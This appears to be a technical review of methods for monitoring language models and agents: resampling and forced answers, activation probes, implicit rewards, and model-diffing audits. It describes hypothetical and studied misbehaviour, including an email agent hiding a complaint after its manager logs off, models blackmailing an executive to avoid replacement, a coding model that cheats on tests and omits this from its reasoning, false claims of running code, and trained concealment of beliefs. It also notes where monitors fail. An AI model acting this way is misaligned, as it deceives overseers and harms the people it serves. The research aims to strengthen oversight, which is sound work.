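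Computing the exact probability is impractical, though. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle et al., 2026) sampled 50 continuations at every step of a chain to find which steps changed the outcome. At that rate, a chain of 300 steps would need 15,000 continuations, and each estimate could still have a standard error of 7 percentage points. A monitor that based its alarms on the highest of 300 noisy estimates would bring back many of the false alarms. An action with a probability of one in 10,000 would almost never appear in 50 continuations.

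Measuring the probability of the model's eventual answer after each reasoning step takes extra computation, but it gives information that is hard to get from the text. In one geometry problem, a step about a possible error in the problem setup left this probability unchanged, while a similar-sounding step about the coordinates of one point raised it from about 52% to 94%.

Forced answers take much less compute, since each needs only a few tokens. But Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, consider them too compute-intensive for routine use, because a chain of n sentences needs up to n + 1 extra passes through the model.

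The larger problem with a forced answer is bias, because the model would not normally have to answer in the middle of its reasoning. At 90 points where a small model already had the right answer, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence that claimed to have found an error and gave a wrong answer. Answers forced immediately afterward were correct only 32.2% of the time. When the model could go on reasoning, it ended up correct 93.6% of the time, almost the same as without the insertion. A monitor relying on forced answers would therefore have reported changes of answer that the model usually went on to reverse.

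How the answer is forced also affects the score. *VERS* (2026) let a model reason until four consecutive forced answers agreed, then compared several ways to proceed. Returning the agreed answer scored 39.5%, 13.7 points lower than letting the model continue reasoning. Ending the reasoning and letting the model write its answer freely scored only 3.9 points lower. *OS-Pruner* (2026) found that some models, when cut off very early, continue reasoning in the answer section. Requiring an immediate answer prevents this, which may explain the difference.

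Prefix resampling avoids this bias if the model wrote the prefix itself and the sampling settings match those in real use. It needs some randomness, because with a sampler that always takes the most probable token, every continuation reproduces the original run, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*. Resampling an agent's run also requires realistic replies from the tools it calls.

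### Predicting an unsafe answer

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) asked whether a monitor could tell from a model's reasoning if the model was about to comply with a harmful request. They gave open reasoning models prompts from three safety benchmarks, cut each chain of thought after every sentence, and had the model write a new final response from each cut. An automated judge labeled each response safe or unsafe. Their method is a version of the early forced answer that uses a full response instead of a single letter.

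A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations at the end of a sentence, predicted safe responses better than monitors that read the text. The score was F1 for safe responses, which combines the share of predicted-safe responses that were safe with the share of safe responses the monitor identified. For the 7-billion-parameter model s1.1-7B on the StrongReject benchmark, the probe scored 69.1, GPT-4.1-nano reading the text scored 52.1, and random guessing scored 27.0. Results on the other two benchmarks were similar. In a smaller comparison, the probe also beat GPT-4.1 and human readers, and the people who had studied 100 labeled examples did worse than those who hadn't.

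In some chains of thought, the model wrote that a request was illegal and should be refused, then answered it anyway, so a reader of the text would have wrongly expected a refusal. However, for a model based on Llama 8B, the best text classifier had a higher area under the precision–recall curve than the probe, though the probe had the higher F1. The area under the curve summarizes performance across thresholds.

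This probe is close to a likelihood readout because it used activations from the last layer, which the model converts into next-token logits. Apart from a rescaling step, the probe amounts to a weighted sum of those logits, with weights learned from examples. Its success suggests that the likelihoods in the middle of a chain of thought carry information about the eventual response, and that this information is spread over many tokens with no obvious connection to refusing.

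Chan and colleagues also tested how early the prediction works. A probe trained on complete chains had an F1 of about 50 before any reasoning, which rose steadily to between 75 and 80 at the end. So the probe could predict a good deal from the prompt alone, and the reasoning improved its predictions. All the models had been safety-trained and then fine-tuned on reasoning problems without further safety training, and refusal was the only behavior tested. The result may not hold for a model that has learned to reason about safety, or for an agent choosing among tool calls.

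### Training the reasoning to predict the output

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) tried to make such predictions easier by changing the model. The method samples several chains and outputs for the same prompt, then scores each output under every chain. The reward for a chain is the log-probability of its own output given that chain, minus the log of that output's average probability across all the chains, with the difference divided by the output's length.

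In the email example, a run that ends in deletion would receive a reward of ln(0.99/0.059), or 2.8, before the division. If deletion had a probability of 0.059 whatever the agent wrote, the reward would be zero. The method therefore rewards reasoning that distinguishes what the model will do from what it might have done. A second term penalizes changes in what the model outputs after a given chain of reasoning, to discourage it from giving its words private meanings.

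To test the effect on safety, they sampled continuations from prefixes of a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning and had monitors predict whether each continuation would be safe. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe continuations. Chance is 50%.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1-nano reading text | Qwen3.5-35B reading text | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
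| HarmBench | 60.5% → 70.2% | 63.8% → 74.6% | 71.4% → 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 64.1% → 67.4% | 68.1% → 73.4% | 74.1% → 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 61.3% → 66.1% | 64.5% → 69.8% | 68.5% → 73.6% |

Every figure rose, and the probe still outperformed both text monitors. The model also gave fewer unsafe responses on two of the benchmarks, which could have changed the prediction task. But on SORRY-Bench the unsafe rate barely changed, from 21.9% to 22.8%, and prediction still improved. These gains are useful, but a monitor that is wrong on a quarter of cases is still weak.

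In a separate experiment, nearly all the improvement from retraining came from the P(chain) part of the averaging formula. Anwar and colleagues began with a coding model that had learned to cheat on tests and leave the cheating out of its reasoning. With its own reasoning, this model solved 12.0% of the tasks properly. With chains written by the retrained model, it solved 47.6%, almost the same as the 48.2% that the retrained model solved by itself. P(output | chain) had therefore barely changed in this respect, so a monitor that compared the two models only on fixed pieces of reasoning would have missed the improvement.

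The more this training makes the written reasoning determine the action, the closer the action's probability gets to 0 or 1 by the time the model acts. That probability is then a poorer guide to how likely the action was before the reasoning began.

### When the answer becomes fixed

Several recent studies have used forced answers to estimate when a model decides, and they often find that it decides early. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence of the model's reasoning. For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. When the task was to select a tool, the choice almost never changed. On multiple-choice and numeric questions, though, the answer flipped and soon reverted about three times per chain, so a monitor should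 not react to a single forced answer.

How early a model's final answer can be detected depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared forced answers, activation probes and a second model reading the text. On general-knowledge questions, forced answers and probes often gave DeepSeek-R1's final answer from the beginning, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, as one would expect if the model was working out the answer as it wrote.

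Scalena and colleagues found that the change tends to be abrupt. In gpt-oss-20b, one sentence typically raised confidence 4.6 times as much as the next most important sentence. The jump came 43–68% of the way through the reasoning for this model, but only 13–23% of the way through for a Gemma 4 model. These figures exclude questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, so they describe the cases where reasoning helped.

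Under a stricter definition, models commit to an answer later. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counted a model as committed only from the point where its forced answer and every later one were correct. In arithmetic problems, this point came near the end of the chain, even when the model could sometimes give the right answer straight away.

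Another reason resampling can make a decision look early is that the continuations include all the reasoning still to come. Du and colleagues found that a small Qwen3 model was more likely than not to reach the correct answer from the first step onward in 61% of responses with its thinking mode on, compared with 24% with it off. They interpret this to mean that the problems were effectively solved before the response began. But the model may still need the reasoning to find the answer, just as someone who reliably does long division on paper is likely to get the right answer but still has to work it out.

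Studies of activations also give mixed evidence on when a model makes its decision. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) used activations from before two models had written any reasoning to predict whether they would call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.9. By contrast, *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that reasons about whether to intervene, and found that its decision was hard to predict until near the end of its reasoning.

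Some early predictions may also detect the name the model is about to write rather than a decision, because the activations have to carry that name when a chain discusses several candidate answers. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained probes at points just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate. The probes identified that candidate 96.6% of the time and the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. With a different model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to read than the named candidate, so the problem is worth checking for but isn't universal. Forced answers could have a related weakness, since a name the model has just mentioned may be the easiest one to repeat.

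Models keep writing after their forced answers have stopped changing. Whether that writing matters depends partly on whether the answer is right. When a small model already had a correct answer, Zhou and colleagues found that continuing made it lose that answer only 3.6% of the time. In *VERS*, where many of the settled answers were wrong, further reasoning raised accuracy by several points. *Drop the Act* (2026) separates two questions: whether a model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable, and whether the written steps caused that answer. Even when a model restates its decision at length, the earlier steps could have been the sole cause of it.

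During a run, a monitor also can't determine whether the answer has changed for the last time, a problem most of these studies don't face. An answer that has been stable for ten sentences may still change before the chain ends.

### What a rising probability says about intent

If the probability of an action rises while the model is still reasoning, and stays high across many sampled continuations, the text so far has made the action hard to avoid. This is reasonable evidence that a decision is forming, and better evidence than a high probability at the moment of action, which might reflect a late change in the reasoning.

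Sampling continuations can also help a monitor distinguish an agent that deletes messages by chance from one that plans to delete message 417 after the manager logs off. The probability of the next action alone is not enough to tell them apart. If an agent has a small, independent chance of deleting each of twenty messages, the probability of at least one deletion falls from 0.62 at the start to 0.38 after ten messages with no deletion. If the agent has a plan, nearly every continuation that runs past the log-off ends in deletion, but the monitor would have to simulate the log-off convincingly to detect this.

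Neither pattern shows why the agent would delete the message. The probability could rise in the same way whether the agent mistook the complaint for spam, followed a careless instruction literally, or wanted to hide the complaint.

A model's stated reasons don't reliably show what caused its decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues changed models' tool decisions by adding a vector to their activations. In one case, a user asked for a song and the only available tool set the volume. The unaltered model explained that it couldn't play music. The altered model set the volume to 100 and justified the call in its reasoning, although the added vector had caused it.

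Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used resampling to test motives more directly in a scenario where models blackmail an executive, apparently to avoid being replaced. For each of four models, they took 20 chains that led to blackmail and drew 100 continuations for each sentence. Sentences about self-preservation were easy to remove, and doing so hardly changed how often blackmail followed. Sentences that laid out a plan had larger effects. They conclude that self-preservation does not meaningfully drive the blackmail.

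The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it tested only whether writing about self-preservation matters. Another of their experiments shows that a motive can affect a model's answer without appearing in the text. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint favoring a wrong answer and selected chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then put progressively longer pieces of those chains into a prompt with no hint. The probability of the hinted answer rose gradually, and no single sentence was responsible. Someone monitoring that probability would have seen the decision forming but could not have learned its cause from the reasoning.

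To learn what caused an action, a monitor has to change the circumstances and check whether the action's probability changes. If the email agent deletes message 417 to hide a complaint, replacing the complaint with a routine notice should make deletion much less likely. Editing the reasoning itself is a less reliable test. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern, the rate of blackmail barely changed. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated itself at the same point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Testing only the handwritten sentences would have led to the wrong conclusion that doubt and ethical concern made little difference to the model's behavior.

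## The reward implied by comparing a trained model with its starting point

Another way to investigate an action is to check whether training made it more likely. In reinforcement learning, each of a model's outputs receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Suppose the email agent's developer still has a copy of the model from before this stage. If the agent is now more likely to archive message 417 than the copy is, training probably rewarded archiving. To turn this guess into a number, the developer can calculate the implicit reward, which is the reward that would explain the change in likelihoods if training had worked perfectly.

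### Working backward to the reward

A model that pursues reward alone can drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers often add a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For a prompt x and possible responses y, training then looks for the policy π (the model viewed as a rule that gives each response a probability) that maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref).

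The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. A larger β means a stronger penalty. (Some papers use β for the inverse of this weight.)

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took the known solution to this problem and ran it backward. For a single prompt, maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the average of ln(π/π_ref) − r/β. Now define the policy

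π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible response, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π* turns the quantity to minimize into KL(π, π*) − ln Z(x). Training cannot change Z(x), because it depends only on the prompt, the reference model and the reward. The KL term reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

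r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x).

The first term is the implicit reward.

Suppose the earlier copy of the email agent had a logit margin of 1 in favor of archiving, so it archived with probability 0.731 and deleted with probability 0.269. Training gives a reward of 1 for archiving and 0 for deleting, and β is 0.5. The optimum multiplies the archive probability by e^(1/0.5), or 7.39, and the delete probability by 1. The results, 5.40 and 0.27, add up to Z, which is 5.67. Dividing by Z gives 0.9526 and 0.0474, the probabilities the agent has now.

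Given β and both sets of probabilities, a monitor can reverse the calculation. For archiving, 0.5 × ln(0.9526/0.731) is 0.13. For deleting, 0.5 × ln(0.0474/0.269) is −0.87. Each result is the true reward minus β ln Z, which is 0.87 here but isn't available to the monitor. This term is the same for both actions, so the difference between the results, 1, equals the difference between the true rewards. In a choice between two tokens, this difference is β times the change in the logit margin, or 0.5 × (3 − 1).

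### Why scores from different prompts don't compare

Two responses to the same prompt share the same Z, so it cancels when one subtracts their scores, but it doesn't cancel between responses to different prompts. Suppose a lenient grader gives 10 for archiving message 418 and 9 for deleting it. If everything else is the same as for message 417, training leads to the same probabilities, since only the difference of 1 matters. The implicit rewards are again 0.13 for archiving and −0.87 for deleting. Deleting message 418, which earned 9, therefore has a lower implicit reward than archiving message 417, which earned 1.

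Rafailov and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, because both lead to the same optimal policy. Even a more thorough comparison of the trained model with its starting point can't distinguish such rewards. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts their average score, which removes this amount but doesn't reveal what it was.

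The maximum possible score also varies from prompt to prompt. If the reference model already gave a response a probability of 0.99, the trained model can't raise it above 1, so the score can't exceed about β × 0.01, however large the reward was. A monitor can use implicit rewards to identify which of several actions training favored in one context, but it can't apply the same alarm threshold to all contexts.

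The same cancellation makes Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) possible. People find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to give each a numerical reward. On the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that they prefer response w to response l is σ(r(w) − r(l)). Replacing each reward with its formula removes Z and leaves a loss that involves only likelihoods:

−ln σ(β ln(π(w|x)/π_ref(w|x)) − β ln(π(l|x)/π_ref(l|x))).

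Minimizing this loss trains the model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In a test on summaries of forum posts, human raters preferred the DPO model's output to that of a standard reinforcement learning method 58% of the time. A model trained this way can also serve as a reward model, since its log-ratios are the rewards it learned from the comparisons.

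The formula applies even if neither kind of training took place. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that any policy is the optimum of its own implicit reward. So for any two models that use the same tokens, one can calculate a reward that would turn the first into the second. Getting a result is therefore no evidence that anyone trained the model on that reward.

### Freedom, love and junk tokens

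Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used this generality to compare models from different companies. Earlier work had found an odd difference between explicit reward models, which are separate models that score responses during training. The same developer had built one on Google's Gemma and another on Meta's Llama, using the same preference data. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom". To see whether the difference came from the underlying language models, Christian and colleagues calculated the reward that would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model.

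The plain log-ratio turned out to be a poor guide because of junk tokens. Let p be Gemma's probability for a token and q be Llama's, so that the log-ratio is ln q − ln p. A meaningless token with a p of one in a trillion and a q of one in 100 million has a log-ratio of 9.2, even though both models would almost never write it. A real answer with a p of 0.2 and a q of 0.6 has a log-ratio of only 1.1. A ranking by log-ratio can therefore fill up with tokens that make almost no difference to either model's behavior.

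Christian and colleagues solved this by multiplying the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p).

This mixture-weighted log-ratio is 0.44 for the real answer and about 0.00000005 for the junk token. Swapping the two models changes only the sign of each score, so the ranking of the tokens reverses.

To test the measure, they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer questions about the best thing in the world with one of ten words, including "authority", "obedience" and "hierarchy". This "authoritarian" Gemma gave one of the ten words on all nine prompts held out from training. They compared it with the original Gemma using eight candidate measures. When the prompt format matched the one from training, four measures, including the mixture-weighted log-ratio but not the plain log-ratio, ranked all ten words in their top ten. Without the matching format,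 the mixture-weighted log-ratio tied for best with a log-ratio weighted only by the fine-tuned model's probability.

The test shows that the weighting removes junk. It is a weak test of whether the measure can uncover a subtle change, because the planted words had become the model's usual answers and anyone who sampled a few replies would have noticed them.

In the comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest among 85,517 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest. The lowest was a pair of asterisks, the Markdown code for bold text, so the largest difference at that end of the ranking was in formatting rather than values. Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion). "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pairing, and the gap usually widened with the size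 of either model.

The implicit reward here only describes how Llama and Gemma differ on one-word answers such as "Freedom", since Llama was not made by retraining Gemma. This description seems reliable because the result holds across so many pairs and matches the scores of reward models built on each family.

The weighting that removes junk tokens can also hide from a monitor rare actions that training has made much more likely. Suppose that training raised the chance of a harmful tool call from one in a million to one in 1,000. The plain log-ratio is 6.9, which should attract attention. The mixture-weighted log-ratio is 0.0035, about a third of the score for a common word that went from 0.50 to 0.51. A monitor with a list of harmful actions could avoid the problem by calculating the plain log-ratio for those actions alone, since the list would contain no junk tokens.

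### Same meaning, different tokens

An implicit reward is computed for a particular string, and strings with the same meaning can get very different scores. Razin and colleagues studied this weakness by training implicit and explicit reward models from the same language models, with the same data and loss. An explicit reward model has an extra output layer that converts the language model's activations for a whole response into a score.

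In Razin and colleagues' simplest experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred responses were four ways of agreeing, and the rejected responses were four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these responses perfectly. The researchers then reworded the responses. The explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This means the implicit models nearly always preferred the disagreeing response when the wording was new.

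Synonyms compete for probability, as "computer" and "PC" do in a multiple-choice question. Training that favors one way of agreeing can therefore lower the implicit reward of the others, and training that suppresses one way of disagreeing can raise the implicit reward of the rest. An explicit reward model doesn't have this problem, because its scores don't have to sum to a fixed total and responses with similar meanings tend to produce similar activations.

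The effect was smaller but still clear in realistic data. The table shows how often each kind of reward model gave the better of two responses the higher score, averaged over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Chance is 50%.

| Training data | Test responses | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind as in training | 64.6% | 75.2% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 60.2% | 66.5% |
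| General chat | Mathematics and code | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Mathematics | Same kind as in training | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 51.5% | 98.8% |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 51.7% | 50.5% |

The implicit models did worse than the explicit models when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When the subject changed, they did as well or better, and Razin and colleagues don't have a full explanation for that advantage. The researchers ruled out subtracting the reference model's log-probability as the cause of the weakness with new wording, because implicit models without a reference had the same trouble.

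In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, the implicit reward of a Llama model trained with DPO also scored lower than four explicit reward models. It averaged 55.4, while they averaged between 61.9 and 70.0. The models had different training data, so the matched comparison by Razin and colleagues is better evidence.

A monitor can partly avoid the problem by adding up the probabilities of equivalent strings before taking the ratio. Suppose that training raised the probability of the plain call `archive_message(417)` from 0.55 to 0.754, while the probability of the same call with the message number in quotation marks fell from 0.10 to 0.05. The separate log-ratios are 0.32 and −0.69, as if training had rewarded the first form and punished the second. The combined probability rose from 0.65 to 0.804, a log-ratio of 0.21, which correctly indicates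 that training favored archiving.

For an agent that reasons before it acts, the ratio should compare the action's probability under each model, averaged over that model's own chains of thought. A log-ratio computed after one fixed chain would not capture how training changes the chains the agent writes.

### Ranking answers the model can't produce

Another possible reason implicit reward models do worse is that they are also generators, so raising the reward of a correct answer means raising its probability. If writing correct answers is much harder than recognizing them, that difficulty might make the model a worse reward model.

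Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. A proposed route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. They trained a small model, Pythia-1B, on pairs in which one response was a valid route and the other was not. On new networks, its implicit reward ranked the valid route higher 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit reward model's 98.0%. But the same model never produced a valid route when they asked it to find one, even for the networks in its training data.

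The two results are compatible because the implicit reward depends on how much a probability has changed, not on how large it is. Razin and colleagues proved that a model can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of δ while its total probability of answering correctly grows by at most a factor of e^(δ/β). With a δ of 1 and a β of 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model had a one-in-a-billion chance of answering correctly, the trained model could rank answers perfectly and have only about a 1-in-45,000 chance of writing a correct one.

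A high implicit reward for a harmful action is therefore a poor predictor of how often the agent will take it. It could still be useful to a monitor, because if training has made the action 22,000 times as likely, the implicit reward will be high even if the action is still too rare to show up in any ordinary test. The monitor would need to report the action's probability as a measure of the current danger, along with the log-ratio, which shows whether training has made the action more or less likely.

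### From a change to an objective

The implicit reward can be taken as the objective that training instilled in the model only if training reached the optimum, or at least came close. Hamidieh and colleagues provide some evidence on whether it does. If the formula holds, the log-ratio of a model trained on a weighted sum of rewards should equal the same weighted sum of the log-ratios of models trained on each reward alone, apart from the constant. The researchers trained small models on separate rewards, combined their log-ratios and compared this prediction with a model trained on the combined reward.

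With reinforcement learning, the prediction was closer than the reference model to the trained model in all 43 cases. The prediction's typical distance from the trained model ranged from about a quarter to a little over half of the reference model's, depending on the set of rewards. With DPO, the prediction was closer in only 13 of 32 cases. So the formula seems to be a fair approximation for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, at least in small models, and a worse one for DPO.

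In 32 of the 43 cases, Hamidieh and colleagues also had to scale up the combined log-ratio, because the training algorithm divides each reward by the spread of rewards for that prompt. The original size of the reward therefore can't be recovered from the trained model. A monitor of such a model could estimate which actions training favored, but not how strongly the developer meant to favor them.

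Different rewards can also change a model in similar ways. Hamidieh and colleagues trained 20 models from the same starting point, each with a reward based on a different measurable property of text, such as readability or variety of vocabulary. The log-ratios varied along only about half as many independent directions as the rewards did. The researchers suggest that the reference model may be easy to push in only a few directions, or that different rewards may favor some of the same behavior. In either case, it could be hard to tell which reward was used from the change in the model alone.

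Reinforcement learning may also use no KL penalty at all, as Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge. β is then zero, and the formula no longer applies. The optimum would put all the probability on the responses with the highest reward, however small their advantage. If the email agent is still moving toward that optimum when training stops, with the probability of archiving at 0.9526, the log-ratio depends heavily on the length of the run, and a small reward over a long run could produce the same number as a large reward over a short one.

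Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, raise a problem that more training would not solve. The derivation assumes that training can set the probability of each response independently, but a real model has a limited number of parameters, so changing one probability changes others. Their smallest example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has one parameter, θ, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. All three start equally likely.

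Suppose nearly all the preference data compare A with C. People usually prefer A, so DPO raises θ, which unavoidably makes B less likely. The implicit reward now ranks A highest and B lowest, even though B has the highest true reward. This can happen even with unlimited data. The distortion is probably much milder in a language model, which has billions of parameters, but the example shows why the implicit reward can describe the model correctly but misrepresent the objective. The trained model does favor A over B, even though nobody rewarded it for doing so.

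That may be the more useful of the two facts for a monitor, since a side effect of training can do as much damage as an intended effect. The larger limitation is that the implicit reward leaves out whatever the trained model shares with the reference model. If both would delete message 417 with probability 0.0474, deletion scores zero, the same as a harmless action whose probability training did not change.

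A pretrained model's values can easily survive later training. Christian and colleagues found the same difference between the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma. Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. Comparing a post-trained Llama with its pretrained version would miss whatever part of this leaning the two share. When Christian and colleagues built reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data, the difference narrowed early in training and then leveled off without closing. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to remove most of it.

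The tendencies that the implicit reward can detect therefore depend on the reference model. Suppose the email agent's chance of deleting the message was 0.01 after pretraining, 0.05 after it learned to imitate example conversations, and still 0.05 after reinforcement learning. Comparing the final model with the one just before reinforcement learning gives a log-ratio of zero, while comparing it with the pretrained model gives 1.6. The log-ratios of successive stages add up to the overall log-ratio, so a developer who has kept a copy of the model from each stage can find out when the tendency appeared. This doesn't work for tendencies already present after pretraining, because the only earlier model has random weights. Such a model gives every token roughly the same probability, so comparing against it yields little more than the trained model's own log-probabilities.

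## Finding what training changed from shifts in token scores

To compute an implicit reward, an auditor has to choose which responses to compare, but the worrying ones may be ones nobody has thought of. For example, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, sometimes claims to have run code when it had no way to run any. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, saw no sign of this with their own test prompts. Only a large automated search had found prompts that trigger it. As Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out, tests written by people cover only the risks they have already imagined.

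Comparing two versions of a model can help an auditor find a hidden behavior without knowing which prompt triggers it. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specialized set of text. Suppose someone has fine-tuned the email agent to delete only complaints from one supplier. Tests that never mention the supplier will miss this. But fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for all text, so it may also have slightly raised the scores of "delete" and "complaint" in places where they don't belong, such as the middle of a recipe.

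### Counting the tokens that rose

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, turned this idea into a search that requires no guess about the behavior:

1. Run both models over the first T tokens of N ordinary web texts, and record every token's logit at every position.
2. Subtract the earlier model's logits from the fine-tuned model's.
3. At each position, keep the K tokens whose logits rose most.
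4. Count how many positions each token was kept at, and list the K tokens with the highest counts.

They suggest using 1,000 texts with 30 positions in each, or 30,000 positions in total, and a K of 100. The invented example below has three positions, a vocabulary of five tokens and a K of 2. Each cell shows a token's logit before and after fine-tuning, with the change in brackets.

| Next token | "The recipe calls for" | "Our train was" | "She opened the" | Times in top two |
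|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete | −5.0 → −3.5 (+1.5) | −4.0 → −2.6 (+1.4) | −4.0 → −3.4 (+0.6) | 3 |
| complaint | −4.0 → −2.8 (+1.2) | −3.0 → −2.3 (+0.7) | −2.0 → −0.9 (+1.1) | 2 |
| late | −2.0 → −2.3 (−0.3) | 6.0 → 6.9 (+0.9) | −1.0 → −1.4 (−0.4) | 1 |
| flour | 6.0 → 5.8 (−0.2) | −5.0 → −5.1 (−0.1) | 2.0 → 2.3 (+0.3) | 0 |
| the | 5.0 → 5.1 (+0.1) | 3.0 → 3.2 (+0.2) | −6.0 → −5.9 (+0.1) | 0 |

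The final list has two words, "delete" and "complaint". Reading samples would hardly have revealed this, because the most probable next token is the same before and after fine-tuning in all three texts. In the recipe, the probability of "delete" rose from about 1 in 82,000 to 1 in 16,000.

Counting works better here than averaging. When Kocher and colleagues ranked tokens by their mean or median change, the results were mostly noise. A count limits the influence of any single large shift, such as the rise of "late" in the train sentence. It also helps with the junk tokens that spoiled the plain log-ratio when Christian and colleagues compared Gemma with Llama. A meaningless token may rise sharply at one position, but to reach the final list it has to do so at thousands. (A few still get through.)

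A single list can mix several subjects, so Kocher and colleagues also tried a method from topic modeling called non-negative matrix factorization. They build a matrix M, with one row per position and one column per token, that contains the K largest increases at each position and zeros everywhere else. They then fit two much smaller matrices with no negative entries, W and H, to minimize the squared error between their product WH and M. Each row of H is a topic, which is a set of weights on tokens, and each row of W gives the strength of every topic at one position. If "delete" and "complaint" tend to rise together at some positions, and "oven" and "butter" at others, two topics, one for each pair, can reproduce most of M.

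They tested this on a model trained on false facts about cake baking and comments in Python code, and asked for five topics. One topic contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly coding words, plus a stray "Cake". A third contained fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. The last two grouped word endings and words with the same spacing and capitalization. An auditor would still need to work out which two of the five mattered.

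### Cake recipes diluted with web text

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from models, often called model organisms, that researchers have trained to have a known behavior so that they can check whether an audit finds it. One popular example is a small Qwen3 model trained on made-up documents about baking, which make claims such as that cakes need frozen butter and an oven at 450 degrees. In one such model, the logit for "cake" rose at 29,862 of 30,000 positions in ordinary web text, by 2.94 on average. An increase of that size multiplies the odds of "cake" relative to a token with an unchanged logit by about 19.

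This signal is strong enough that other methods find it easily too. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compares the two models' internal activations instead of their logits. Its method, the Activation Difference Lens, averages the difference over 10,000 random texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. It translates these averages into related tokens, or adds them back to the fine-tuned model to make its writing more like the training data. An auditing agent with these results identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91% of 33 test models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many exchanges.

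Minder and colleagues took their success as a warning about the test models. When they mixed ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data, the traces faded quickly. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5 for its description of the training. The added text sometimes weakened the planted beliefs too, so the traces may have faded partly because the model had learned less.

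Kocher and colleagues ran the same kind of test with amounts of web text ranging from none to twice the amount of baking documents. At every ratio, a larger share of the tokens were relevant to baking with Diff Mining than with the activation method. A GPT-5 agent also described the training better when given the Diff Mining list than when given the activation results. This is probably because Diff Mining can use small increases in the scores of tokens that are far too improbable to sample, whereas the activation method needs a strong average signal.

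I trust the direction of this result more than its size. Kocher and colleagues compared their method with a version of the activation method that uses the model's own output layer to translate activations into tokens, although Minder and colleagues had already found another translation that worked better. The agent was also instructed to trust the token list over its conversations with the model if the two supported different hypotheses. That helps when the list is right, as it was here, but in a real audit it could make the agent keep relying on a misleading word.

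### A third of 52 hidden beliefs

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted beliefs about what reward models prefer. One was that they favor recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. In an earlier contest built around the same beliefs, not every team of researchers uncovered the planted objective, even after tens of hours of work.

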